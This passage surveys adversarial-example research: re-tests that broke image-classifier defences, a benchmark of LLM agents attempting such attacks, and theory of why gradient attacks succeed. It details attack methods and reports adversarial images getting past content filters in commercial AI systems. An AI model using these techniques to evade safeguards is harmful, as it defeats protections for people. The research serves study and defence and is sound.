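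Defense-GAN replaces each handwritten digit with the closest image that a generator network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found misleading digits among the generator's own outputs. A perfect version of the defence would have left these unchanged, so its accuracy would have been 0%. The real version finds the closest image only approximately, and its errors spoiled the attack. A second attack, which used an approximate backward pass, succeeded on 45% of digits. This was the one defence that they broke only partly, and its remaining robustness came from the errors in its search for the closest image.

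The table shows the accuracy that each of the nine defences retained under the limit its authors had chosen. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs.

| Defence | Images | What spoiled the gradient | Accuracy left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Jumps | 0% |
| Compression, cropping and patching of the input | ImageNet | Jumps and randomness | 0% |
| Switching off random units | CIFAR-10 | Randomness | 0% |
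| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Randomness | 0% |
| Detection by distance to neighbouring inputs | CIFAR-10 | (see below) | 5% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Long loop | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Long loop | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Nothing | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Nothing | 15% |

The detector in the fifth row fits the pattern less well. Athalye and colleagues group it with the shattered gradients, but they got past it with high-confidence misleading images made for the undefended classifier, without trying to evade the detector. They could not lower the figures claimed for the last two defences. The 15% for cascade adversarial training is still weak, because its limit was half that for ordinary adversarial training.

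Athalye and Carlini also re-tested two defences from CVPR 2018, a computer-vision conference. With existing techniques, they reduced both to 0% accuracy.

### Defences whose authors had tried to break them

These results changed how researchers tested defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences whose authors tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether the newer defences were therefore robust, Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen from leading conferences, covering a range of ideas, and got past all of them using existing techniques.

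Some of the original tests stopped the attack too early. One defence trains several networks to give different probabilities to the wrong classes, then averages their predictions. The original evaluation reported a robust accuracy of 48.4% when changes to the image were limited to 0.01 and the attack took ten steps per run. Tripling the step size reduced this to 26%. With 50 steps it was 20%, with 250 steps 10%, and with three runs per image 7%. To mislead the model on the remaining images, Tramèr and colleagues switched to an attack that starts from a distant misclassified image and moves along the boundary between classes towards the original. Repeating this attack a few times reduced accuracy to 0%.

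Other defences, such as k-winners-take-all, took more thought to break. Its designers wanted to make the gradient useless to attackers. Each layer of the network keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs are kept, so the loss changes abruptly, and the gradient at one point is no guide to the loss even a short distance away. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the average slope over a wider neighbourhood, using 20,000 random points at each of 100 steps. This took two million evaluations per image, which is a lot of computation but feasible. The designers had reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for their adversarially trained version, and the new attack reduced it to 0.16%.

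Another defence adds noise to an image and rejects it if the model's scores shift unusually. Standard attacks tend to produce images that are either very close to a boundary between classes or classified with abnormally high confidence, and the detector can spot both. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for changes that made the model's scores match those of an ordinary image from another class, averaging over the noise. The designers had claimed that their defence detected 71.4% of attacks. This attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught none of the images.

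One complex defence was so random that it misclassified unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the defence misclassified it. Another defence blends each input with other images and averages the model's predictions. Its developers reported about 57% accuracy under their own adaptive attack, but Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 43.9%. The same adversarially trained model had 42.5% accuracy without blending, so blending added only 1.4 percentage points.

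Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. This weakens the popular argument, because an attacker couldn't have expected one gradient search to work against every model. The designers had often tried standard gradient attacks themselves, and these had failed. Tramèr and colleagues still kept their attacks as close as they could to ordinary gradient descent. Their skill went mainly into choosing what to differentiate, which was often a different loss or a simplified version of the defence. The re-tests are therefore good evidence that experts can find misleading inputs for these models, but much weaker evidence that the models' own gradients lead to them.

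### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a 2024 defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, gives the network copies of the image at several resolutions, all with random noise added. It combines predictions from several layers using a rule called CrossMax, which rescales the layers' scores and returns the third-highest score for each class, so one or two layers with extreme scores can't decide the answer alone. Its designers reported robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) at a limit of 8/255, without adversarial training.

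This was worth taking seriously because the designers had tested the defence with AutoAttack. They had also shown that following the gradient from a blank image towards "cat" produced cat-like features, which earlier researchers had seen in models that really were robust.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) plotted the loss around an image along two directions, one towards a misleading input and the other random. The surface was covered in spikes. It became much smoother when they fixed the random choices, and when they averaged over many random choices, a broad slope appeared with only small spikes on it. To test the attack that the defence's designers had used, they retrained the model's last layer so that every image was certain to have a misleading input nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time.

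They then built a stronger attack in stages, testing it on copies of the defence that they had trained with the designers' code. The table shows robust accuracy after each stage.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| …run on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| …with gradients averaged over random choices | 27.5% | 19.5% |
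| …with more averaging and a loss based on raw scores | 11.3% | 13.8% |

On CIFAR-10, removing CrossMax improved the attack most. CrossMax's output for each class depends on whichever layer ranks third, and a small change to the image can alter which layer that is. This probably explains why it made the gradient a poor guide for the search. Zhang and colleagues searched on a copy of the defence that averages the layers' predictions instead, then tested the resulting images on the real defence. Replacing the problematic component in both the forward and backward passes worked well here, unlike in the 2018 attacks.

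These figures come from 100 test images and varied by a few points between runs. Zhang and colleagues also did not test the larger, adversarially trained models that had given the designers their best reported results, because those models were not public. Fort found a serious bug in an earlier version of the re-test. The attack measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could be ten times the permitted size. Such a bug can make a defence look weaker than it is, and Zhang and colleagues now recommend checking the final images with a separate program.

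### Can a program do the adapting?

If breaking defences takes expert judgement, a program that could do it alone would make attackers much stronger. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could. It gave AI agents (language models that can read files, write code and run it) 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent succeeded if it cut a defence's accuracy to less than half its original value.

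An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences. (One caption in the paper gives 17% for the real defences.) The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. The exercises contain real defence ideas, rewritten to be easy to analyse. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in messy research code. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow library.

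The agents had to work in four stages, so the results show where they got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences running in a usable form and made 22 of them differentiable. Its single-step attack worked on 13 and its multi-step attack on 11. When a defence had obfuscated gradients, meaning that the agent could compute a gradient but following it didn't produce a misleading input, the agent never found the right fix. Giving it a published paper that explained how to break the defence didn't help much.

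These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and AI agents have become far better at programming since, so the percentages are a poor guide to what an agent could do now. But in these tests, having access to the weights and a standard gradient attack was not enough to break most of the defences.

### Which defences get attacked

In the three large re-tests, attackers did not choose defences for their weakness, which would have made the results misleading. Carlini and Wagner tested the first detectors published, Athalye and colleagues tested every defence of a certain kind from one conference, and Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defence they had initially selected.

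The evidence from re-tests has gaps. When Carlini and colleagues assembled their benchmark, they found 1,652 papers that might propose a defence, but put the number of peer-reviewed defences that later work had shown to be ineffective at just over thirty. They narrowed the list to 211 varied defences with public code, but could get the defences from only 46 papers to run. A defence whose code doesn't run may remain unbroken only because nobody can test it. Researchers also rarely consider breaking a single defence publishable, so failed attempts are probably even less visible. Nicholas Carlini is a co-author of every re-test described in this section, though others have reached similar conclusions. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack results came from a different group, and part of the attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere began as a separate study.

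Deployed systems are not obviously better protected. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues used plain PGD on public image models and sent the resulting images to commercial systems whose weights and design they didn't know, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In tests on identifying people and getting past content filters, the attacks succeeded 22% to 100% of the time across six systems.

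Adversarial training and certified defences have both lasted. Adversarial training, which changes how the model classifies misleading inputs, has kept most of its claimed robustness through repeated attacks, though it still leaves many images vulnerable. Certified defences come with a proof that rules misleading inputs out. The defences that Athalye and colleagues reduced to 0% accuracy had only masked the gradient, so even repeated failures of that kind don't show whether these two approaches must fail as well.

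## Why does following the gradient usually succeed?

Even one step along the gradient often finds an input that misleads a network not trained to resist attacks. This needs explaining, because a gradient describes a function only near the point where it is computed. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks are close to linear over the distances that matter to an attacker. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so a gradient computed at one point also describes the function far from that point.

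Goodfellow and colleagues traced the near-linearity of networks to the way people design them. Each unit in a network takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function, called an activation, to the result. The common ReLU activation returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so its graph is two straight lines. Some older networks use S-shaped activations, but designers tune them to stay mostly in the middle of the curve, which is nearly straight. Both choices make networks easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore saw a tension between making networks easy to train and making them resist attack, though they thought better training methods might remove it.

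"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argued that neural networks are easy to mislead because they are nearly linear. Its main evidence was that an attack designed for linear models also worked on networks. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network misclassified 87% of images altered by a single gradient step. This shows that the gradient was still a useful guide at the end of the step, but not that the network was nearly linear, since a loss can curve a great deal and still rise.

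### Three sufficient conditions

Exact linearity isn't necessary. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, give a short argument that shows how much a gradient may vary. Take a classifier with two classes whose answer depends on whether a score f(x) is positive or negative, and an input x with a positive score. Suppose that three conditions hold for some numbers a and C:

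- Small score: f(x) is at most a.
- Large gradient: the length of ∇f(x) is at least C.
- Steady gradient: at every point within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient differs from ∇f(x) by a vector of length at most C/3.

Everywhere within that distance, the gradient then has a length of at least C − C/3 = 2C/3. Let the attacker go downhill by gradient flow, which means taking infinitely small steps and following the gradient as it turns. The score falls by at least 2C/3 for each unit of distance, so over a distance of 2a/C it falls by at least

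(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3

The score started at a or less, so it is now negative and the classifier's answer has changed.

A single straight step of the same length also works. The score falls along the original direction at a rate of at least the original gradient's length minus C/3, which is again at least 2C/3. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*.

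The change is small only if a/C is small compared with the length of the input, which is often true in high dimensions. Suppose an input x has d values of typical size 1, so its length is about √d, and the score is w · x, where w is a vector of length 1 in a random direction. In high dimensions, w is nearly at right angles to x, so the score is usually around 1. The gradient is w, which has length 1, so the attacker has to move a distance of about 1, which is the input's length divided by √d. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528 and √d is about 388, so the change is about 0.3% of the image's length. This is the same √n advantage over random noise as in the earlier linear example. Daniely and Mehalel note that a much shorter change usually won't flip the sign of a random linear function.

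### Networks with random weights

The three conditions are hard to prove for trained networks, because the weights depend on the training data in complicated ways. Theorists have therefore started with random weights, which a network has just before training. Such a network has learned nothing, so its answers are neither right nor wrong, and the theorems show only that a small change to the input flips the answer.

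Bubeck and colleagues study a network with one layer of k units:

f(x) = (1/√k) · ( a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + aₖψ(wₖ·x) )

Here ψ is the activation, each wᵢ is a random vector of length about 1, and each aᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. The input has length √d. All three conditions follow from the way random terms add up:

- The score is a sum of k terms of size about 1 with random signs. The sum is typically about √k, and dividing by √k makes the score about 1.
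- The gradient is a similar sum of random vectors, so its length is also about 1.
- If ψ is smooth, the gradient changes by at most about 1/√d per unit of distance, ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 10,000, a move of length 2 changes the gradient by roughly 0.02, and the argument allows a third.

A gradient step of length about ‖x‖/√d flips the network's answer with high probability. ReLU needs a separate proof because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 when a unit switches on, so the gradient is never smooth at very small scales. For ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues could also have used a step in the direction a₁w₁ + … + aₖwₖ, which doesn't depend on x, so the same direction works for most inputs.

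Daniely and Schacham's earlier theorem also covers deeper networks, but only if the layers get narrower. They conjectured that this condition was unnecessary, and later work has mostly removed it. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) allows any fixed number of layers as long as their widths (the number of units in each) are not too different. Montanari and Wu drop the upper limit on width. Their proof needs the function to be nearly linear only along the gradient, whereas the earlier proofs show that it is nearly linear in every direction around x.

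These theorems are about fully connected networks, where every unit receives the output of every unit in the previous layer. Convolutional networks apply the same weights at each position in an image, which makes the weights less independent. In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, Daniely (2025) proved that small changes can flip the answers of such networks but gave no method for finding them. Daniely and Mehalel then proved that a single gradient step finds such a change with at least 95% probability.

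The table gives the conditions of each result. "Fixed" means that the number of layers doesn't grow with d.

| Result | Layers | Width | Activation | Search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniely and Schacham | Fixed | Each layer a vanishing fraction of the one before | ReLU | Many small steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues, smooth case | Two | Less than exponential in d | Smooth | One step |
| Bubeck and colleagues, ReLU case | Two | Above about d log² d and below about exp(d^0.24) | ReLU | One step |
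| Bartlett and colleagues | Fixed | Narrowest layer above a power of the logarithm of the widest | ReLU | One step |
| Montanari and Wu | Two or more | Any, if it grows with d | Almost any continuous function | One step |
| Daniely | Fixed, convolutional | Above logarithmic in the input size | ReLU | None given |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Fixed, convolutional | Limited growth from layer to layer | Smooth, so not ReLU | One step |

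Daniely and Mehalel's proof requires an activation with bounded first and second derivatives, though they conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLU. The proof also requires the image to have many positions. With more positions, each accounts for a smaller share of the gradient, which helps keep the gradient steady.

The limit on depth is partly unavoidable. Bartlett and colleagues show that if the number of layers grows as a power of d, a random ReLU network can compute an almost constant function, so a small change to the input can't flip the answer. But for activations with σ(−x) = −σ(x), such as many S-shaped ones, Daniely proves that small misleading changes exist at any depth and width, provided the first layer is convolutional. His proof relies on concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces, rather than on the gradient, so it leaves open whether a gradient-guided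 search would find these changes.

### Networks after training

Training could destroy any of the three conditions. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear, and in the measurements mentioned earlier, trained networks were less linear along the attack direction than along random ones. So the theorems on random networks explain why a network is vulnerable before training, but not why it is still vulnerable afterwards.

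Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a large enough network can represent a function that resists small changes to its input, but that ordinary training doesn't require it to. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) prove that in one setting, training reliably produces a non-robust network even though a robust one exists.

They study two-layer ReLU networks that sort inputs into two classes. Each training input has length √d, and different inputs are nearly perpendicular. A robust network with at least one unit per training example exists if the inner product of any two different inputs has a size of at most c·d, for some constant c below 1. The construction gives each example its own unit, which switches on only for inputs near that example. Changing the network's answer on any training example then requires changing the input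 by a distance of more than √d(1 − c)/4. No network could do much better, since two training inputs are never more than 2√d apart.

Vardi and colleagues then consider a network of any width that gradient flow trains with a standard loss. According to an earlier theorem by other researchers, once the network classifies every training example correctly with a low enough loss, its weights move towards a solution of a particular kind. Such a solution is a stationary point of the problem of making the weights as small as possible while every example scores at least 1 on the correct side of zero. Vardi and colleagues prove that every stationary point of this problem is non-robust, under two further assumptions about the data:

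- Each class makes up at least a constant share of the examples.
- The number of examples, m, is at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest inner product between two inputs, ignoring its sign.

An attacker can then change the predicted class of every training example by adding or subtracting the same vector. This vector is a multiple of the sum of all training inputs, each multiplied by the sign of its class (+1 or −1). Its length is at most of order √(d/m). For m ≈ √d inputs in random directions, this is about d^(1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 10,000, the attacker needs a change of length about 10, up to a constant factor, while the inputs have length 100.

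They give an example of why small weights can be harmful. The training set has 10,000 inputs with 10,000 values each, and input i has the value 100 in position i and zeros everywhere else. The first 5,000 inputs belong to the positive class and the rest to the negative class. Two networks each have 10,000 units, and unit j depends only on position j. Units for positive examples add to the score, and those for negative examples subtract from it.

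| | Robust network | Small-weight network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output of unit j | max(0, 0.02·xⱼ − 1) | max(0, 0.01·xⱼ) |
| Score on a positive training input | 1 | 1 |
| Value at which another unit switches on | Above 50 | Above 0 |
| Score after adding 0.04 to each of the 5,000 negative positions | 1 | −1 |

In the small-weight network, each of the 5,000 units subtracts 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004 from the score, for a total of 2. The change to the input has a length of 0.04 × √5,000 ≈ 2.8. The same change has no effect on the robust network, where no change shorter than 50 flips the answer. Both networks classify the training data perfectly, but the small-weight network is the better solution to the problem that training moves towards solving, because its weights are smaller. For a linear classifier, the smallest weights that keep every score at 1 or above also keep the training examples as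 far as possible from the boundary between classes, but the example shows that this can fail when there is a layer of ReLU units.

The theorem also explains why the same misleading change often works on several models. The harmful vector depends only on the training data, so it works on every network that this kind of training can produce.

Real datasets are usually much larger than the theorem allows. Vardi and colleagues tested larger datasets with random inputs and labels, using up to d^1.5 examples (about 32,000 when d is 1,000). A single vector much shorter than √d still flipped the classification of every example whose score was close to the minimum, and these made up at least 92% of the data. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 units hardly changed the vector length required.

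But these are two-layer networks trained on artificial data, and the theorem doesn't cover inputs outside the training set. It also proves only that misleading inputs exist, not that a gradient search finds them. In the small-weight network, the other units are exactly at the point where they switch on. Software usually sets the slope of ReLU to zero there, so the gradient at a training input would leave out the 5,000 units that the attacker needs. Starting the search a small random step away from the training input would switch on about half of them and restore a useful gradient.

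### Fragile but useful patterns

Vardi and colleagues explain vulnerability by the way training chooses among networks. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) instead looked to the data, arguing that images contain patterns that help predict the class but that a tiny change can erase or reverse. People don't notice these patterns, but a network trained only for accuracy uses them because they work on ordinary images.

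They tested this with deliberately mislabelled data, in an experiment that Gorton and Lewis (2025) summarise in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. For example, they changed a photograph of a dog slightly until a network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". The label looks wrong to a person, but a new network trained on such images learns to classify unaltered images correctly. If the changes were just noise that exploited one network's faults, the new network could not have learned anything about real cats from them.

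This is good evidence that misleading changes contain information about the class. It also helps explain why they transfer between models, since two networks trained on similar images will probably pick up many of the same patterns. It is compatible with the linearity hypothesis because, as Montanari and Wu point out, a network can rely on fragile patterns and also be nearly linear. Fragile patterns would explain which directions are harmful, and near-linearity would explain why a simple search can find them.

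### Superposition

A more recent explanation starts from how networks store information. Researchers who study the inside of networks often assume that a network represents each feature of its input, such as "has fur", by a direction in the space of its units' outputs. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but a network can represent more than n features if it lets the directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and it works well on ordinary inputs because only a few features are present at a time.

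The overlap causes interference. If feature j has direction vⱼ and strength aⱼ, the network reads its strength as

aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

where the directions have length 1 and the sum is the contribution of all the other features. Suppose 1,000 other features each overlap with feature j by 0.02. An attacker who raises each of them by only 0.05 raises the reading of feature j by 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1. Ordinary images would hardly ever contain that combination of features, but the gradient shows the attacker how to produce it.

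In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this on an artificial task where they could calculate the correct answer for any input. Each input contains several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The network is linear and must compress the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes.

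PGD's changes closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). This is weaker support than it seems, because in a linear network the predicted change is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, so a gradient attack should find it. The other tests on this task are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempts produced no misleading inputs. An attacker could still change the network's answer, but only by changing the evidence so much that the correct answer changed too.

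That result corrects the linearity hypothesis, since this network is perfectly linear and has no misleading inputs. Linearity makes a score easy to change, but whether the correct answer stays the same depends on which parts of the input affect the score.

Stevinson and colleagues also tested how often an attack on one network works on another trained from different random starting weights. When different classes' evidence appeared independently in the training data, the networks arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

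They then trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer just before the output. For each successful attack, they compared the changes in the scores of uninvolved classes with the changes the overlaps predicted. On CIFAR-10, the average correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Overlap therefore explains much less of what attacks do when the network is less compressed. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, which suggests that other causes matter more there. Even without a narrow layer, strong pressure towards small weights during training made the network use fewer dimensions, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

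Gorton and Lewis studied whether changing superposition changes robustness, and vice versa. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition and generally made the networks easier to attack, except for a dip in vulnerability when the features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the overlaps probably matters too.

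In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only how superposition changes with robustness. They took versions of ResNet-18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained against attacks of different strengths. They then trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe each classifier's inner activity using a small number of features. The description was more accurate for more robust classifiers, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. PGD images also activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary images in the classifier's last stage. But nobody has a way to reduce superposition directly in a real network and see whether the network becomes harder to attack, so Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't say how much of the vulnerability superposition causes.

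Superposition could also explain the mislabelled-data experiment, because a misleading change would activate a mixture of real features that overlap with the target class. Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's fragility to the pattern itself, whereas Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what it overlaps with. Their artificial task supports this view, since the network became vulnerable even though the data contained no fragile patterns. They claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

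### Where the argument fails

Some networks resist the single gradient step that works so well on random ones. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images produced by the fast gradient sign method, its error rate under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Images made to mislead the original network misled the new one only 19.6% of the time, so the new network's resistance didn't come only from having a gradient that was useless to an attacker. The attack changes every pixel by 0.25, so on a digit of 784 pixels the step has an l2 length of 7, which is at least seven times the input's length divided by √d. If the score were small and the gradient large and steady over that distance, the attack should have succeeded on nearly every image.

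At least one of the three conditions must therefore fail on most images. Bubeck and colleagues note that networks trained against single-step attacks remain vulnerable to many-step attacks, and that explaining this theoretically remains a challenge. The vulnerability suggests that these networks' gradient is no longer steady, so the attacker has to recompute the direction after moving from the starting point. Networks trained against many-step attacks resist those too. On the digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues attacked, recomputing the gradient over many steps helped the attacker only a little.

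The argument also fails if the gradient is too small. If its length is at most G everywhere within a certain distance of x, moving a distance r within that region changes the score by at most G × r. The attacker therefore has to move at least s/G to bring a score of s to zero. In the robust network with 10,000 units, the gradient near a training input has length 0.02 and the score is 1, so the attacker has to move at least 1/0.02 = 50. In the small-weight network, the 5,000 negative units contribute a gradient of length 0.01 × √5,000 ≈ 0.71 once they switch on, and a move of about 1.4 is enough. The bound has to hold throughout the region, not only at x, because gradient masking can make the gradient zero at x.

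## Must every accurate model have misleading inputs?

Even a network trained against attacks gets some ordinary inputs wrong. Several theorems show that, for certain kinds of data, these errors alone are enough to put almost every input close to one that the network gets wrong. The theorems hold for any classifier, however it was built or trained, and don't involve gradients. They rely on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional spaces. In such a space, if a set contains a reasonable share of the probability, nearly all the rest lies close to it.

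### The Gaussian case

Suppose that each input is a list of d independent values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a model errs on a share p of these inputs. The errors could take a very simple shape, where the model errs whenever the first value is below a threshold t. Then p = Φ(t), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal value is below t, so t = Φ⁻¹(p). An input lies within a distance r of an error if its first value is below t + r. The share of inputs that do is

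Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r)

The flat-sided region is the defender's best case. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the main tool in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018), no other set with probability p has fewer inputs within distance r. The formula is therefore a lower bound for every model, whatever shape its errors take, including many small pockets scattered through the space.

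With an error rate p of 1%, Φ⁻¹(p) is −2.33, so at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error and at least 99% lie within 4.65. These distances don't depend on the number of dimensions, d, but a typical input has a length of about √d. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 3,072 and the length is about 55. A change of about 4% of that length is therefore enough to reach an error from at least half of all inputs, and about 8% is enough from at least 99%.

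Improving a model's accuracy raises the bound only slowly. If the error rate falls from 1% to one in a million, the distance within which half of all inputs have an error rises from 2.33 to 4.75. The bound applies unless the model makes no errors.

### From static to images

An image made of independent normal values looks like television static, so the result needs extending before it applies to photographs. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied two classes of points in 500 dimensions, one on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. If a model misclassifies a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − p)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. For p = 1% this is about 0.10, while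 two random points on the sphere are usually about 1.4 apart.

One of the networks classified 20 million random points without a mistake. A PGD search that kept each point on its own sphere, so that the correct answer couldn't change, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 on the inner sphere.

The task still has a robust solution. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) point out in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* that a classifier can compare the input's length with 1.15. This classifier makes no errors and resists every change shorter than 0.15.

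Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network to a perfect solution. Its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, α₁z₁² + … + αₙzₙ² = 1, where z is a rotated copy of the input, and it makes no errors if every α is between 0.59 and 1. Training on 50 million points put every α in that range, so no misleading inputs existed. Training on one million points left most of the 500 α values outside the range, yet the network still made no mistakes on 20 million random points. A random point spreads its length over all 500 directions, so the effects of the wrong values average out. An attacker can find an error by moving the point towards the directions where α is wrong.

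Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, showed that the argument works in any concentrated space. Suppose that more than 99% of all points lie within a distance b of any set containing at least half the probability, and that a model errs on 1% of points. If fewer than half of all points were within b of an error, the remaining points would contain more than half the probability, so more than 99% of all points would lie within b of them. But none of the errors would, and the errors are 1% of all points, which is a contradiction. So at least half of all points lie within b of an error, and applying the property again to this half shows that more than 99% lie within 2b of an error.

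This covers, for example, inputs with n independent features, where the distance is the number of features that differ. In this case, b is of order √n, so with 10,000 features an attacker needs to change on the order of 100 of them. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an algorithm can find such changes in polynomial time.

Fawzi and colleagues came closer to real images. They assume that a generator g turns a list of d normal values into an image, as some image-generating networks do, and that g is smooth, meaning that moving the list by a distance s moves the image by at most L·s. If no class makes up more than half of the images, then for any classifier at least a share

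1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²))

of images change class when the attacker may move them by η. With η = 2L this is more than 80%. If the images are scaled to have the same average length as the lists, that length is about √d, so the change is relatively small when d is large and L is not.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, don't need a generator. They consider images as points in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, and assume only that the probability density of each class never exceeds some number U. Take a class to which the model assigns at most half of the cube. A random image from that class is either misclassified already or within an l2 distance ε of an image that the model assigns to another class, with probability at least

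1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) identifies the 2π in the exponent of the published theorem as a misprint. If the class were spread evenly over the whole cube, U would be 1, and a change of length 1 would be enough for 99.3% of its images. By comparison, the diagonal of the cube for 32 by 32 colour images is 55 long.

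The theorem is much weaker for l∞ changes. At a limit of 8/255 per pixel, the formula gives a negative probability even with U = 1, so it guarantees nothing.

| Theorem | Data | The attack succeeds if | Covers a model with no errors? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gilmer and colleagues | Evenly spread over a sphere | The model misclassifies the changed input | No |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated distribution | The model misclassifies the changed input | No |
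| Fawzi and colleagues | Output of a smooth generator | The model's answer changes | Yes |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Classes of limited density on a sphere or cube | The model's answer differs from the original input's class | Yes |

The last column matters because a changed input is misleading only if its correct answer has stayed the same. A perfect model gives the correct answer for every possible input. According to the theorems of Fawzi and Shafahi, a small change to most inputs alters even this model's answer, so the correct answer must have changed too. Their assumptions therefore imply that a tiny change can usually alter the correct answer itself, for example from cat to dog, as well as the answer of a fragile model.

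Small changes to a photograph don't usually fool people. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if only large changes can fool human vision, then natural images can't come from a smooth generator with very many inputs. The generators they tested had 100 inputs, and for these the bounds were loose enough to be consistent with human vision.

### Do real images concentrate?

Shafahi and colleagues' bound depends heavily on U. Suppose the images in a class use only half the range of each of their 3,072 values. The class then fills a fraction 2^−3,072 of the cube, so U is at least 2^3,072, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 26. A change of that length moves a typical pixel value by 0.47, almost halfway from black to white.

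*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples with Small Hamming Distance* (2019) makes a related objection. The natural images of a class may occupy a tiny fraction of the region of inputs that the model assigns to that class. If they are all far from the region's boundary, a theorem about most of the region's volume doesn't explain why those images are vulnerable.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how little room image classes take up, using photographs of seeds and food, and AI-generated pictures classed by generator. For each class, they fitted a box around its images, aligned with the directions in which those images vary most, and computed λ from the box's volume, e^(−λn). The half-range class above has λ = 0.69. At 32 by 32 pixels, the image classes averaged 0.80 for seeds, 0.82 for food and 1.28 for generated pictures. At 96 by 96, all three averages were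 above 2.2.

The exact values of λ are doubtful. The method needs more images than dimensions, so the team flipped, rotated, cropped and compressed the originals to make at least 30,000 per class. The seed classes had only 300 originals each, and altered copies may miss much of the variety in a real class. But λ would have to be almost zero for the theorem to apply to the changes that attackers use, which in these experiments had mean squared values of about 10⁻⁴ or less.

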